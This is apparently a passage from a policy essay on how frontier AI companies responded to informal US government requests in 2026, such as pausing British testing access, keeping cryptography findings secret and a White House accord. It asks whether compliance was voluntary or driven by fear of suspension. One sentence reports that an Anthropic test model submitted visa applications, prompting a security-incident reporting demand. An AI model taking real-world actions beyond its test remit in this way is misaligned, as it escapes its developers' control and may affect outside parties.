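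The two requests with the clearest effects both made AI testing less open. British evaluators briefly lost access, and the cryptography findings stayed largely secret. There were reasonable security grounds for some of that secrecy, but neither request led a company to publish more, and only the accord included a request for more safety checks.

Even the requests that worked differed from a law in important ways. The public learned of the British request from journalists, and officials dropped it in under three weeks without explaining why. Companies could not appeal against it, and Britain could not point to a rule that Washington had misapplied. A law would have taken longer to introduce, but it would have been public and applied to every company within its terms.

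### Whether any request was free of threat

A sceptic could reply that these were not really requests. The government had suspended two Anthropic models in June, so every company knew what might happen if it refused. On that view, the companies' behaviour in the autumn is evidence of how they respond to threats, not of what they would do voluntarily.

Much evidence supports this. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. VandeHei reports that the administration has since "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. Anthropic, which had suffered the suspension, also seems to have been the first to comply, over both British testing and cryptography.

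Officials' language hardened as well. On 9 October the new task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. An Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the demand. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is unclear which law, if any, would have let the task force punish a company that did not report. Less than two years after revoking the duty to report test results, the administration was telling companies to report security incidents.

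Officials have started to invoke the accord for wider purposes, which is easier to do with a vague promise than with a statute. Caputo and colleagues report that on 5 December the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, called on developers to act responsibly over encryption, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". None of the accord's four points mentions cryptography research or includes a request that companies consult the government before publishing.

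But fear of the government does not by itself explain why companies responded so differently to the three requests it made within a few months. Fear also did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from publicly arguing against slowing cryptography research while the NSA was still considering new rules. Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's terms earlier in the year and faced serious consequences. It complies with some demands and resists others, which suggests that it considers the burden of each demand and whether it agrees with it.

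The companies' decision to tell the government about the weaknesses comes closest to voluntary conduct, because they appear to have done so before anyone asked them to pause. But even that decision was not clearly voluntary. In June, while negotiating the end of its suspension, Anthropic had promised agencies earlier access to models with such abilities. OpenAI had made no such public promise, but it had just limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

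A public refusal that brought no retaliation would be much better evidence that companies were free to say no. Microsoft and Amazon are the closest examples, but it is impossible to tell whether they refused without knowing whether the White House asked them to sign.
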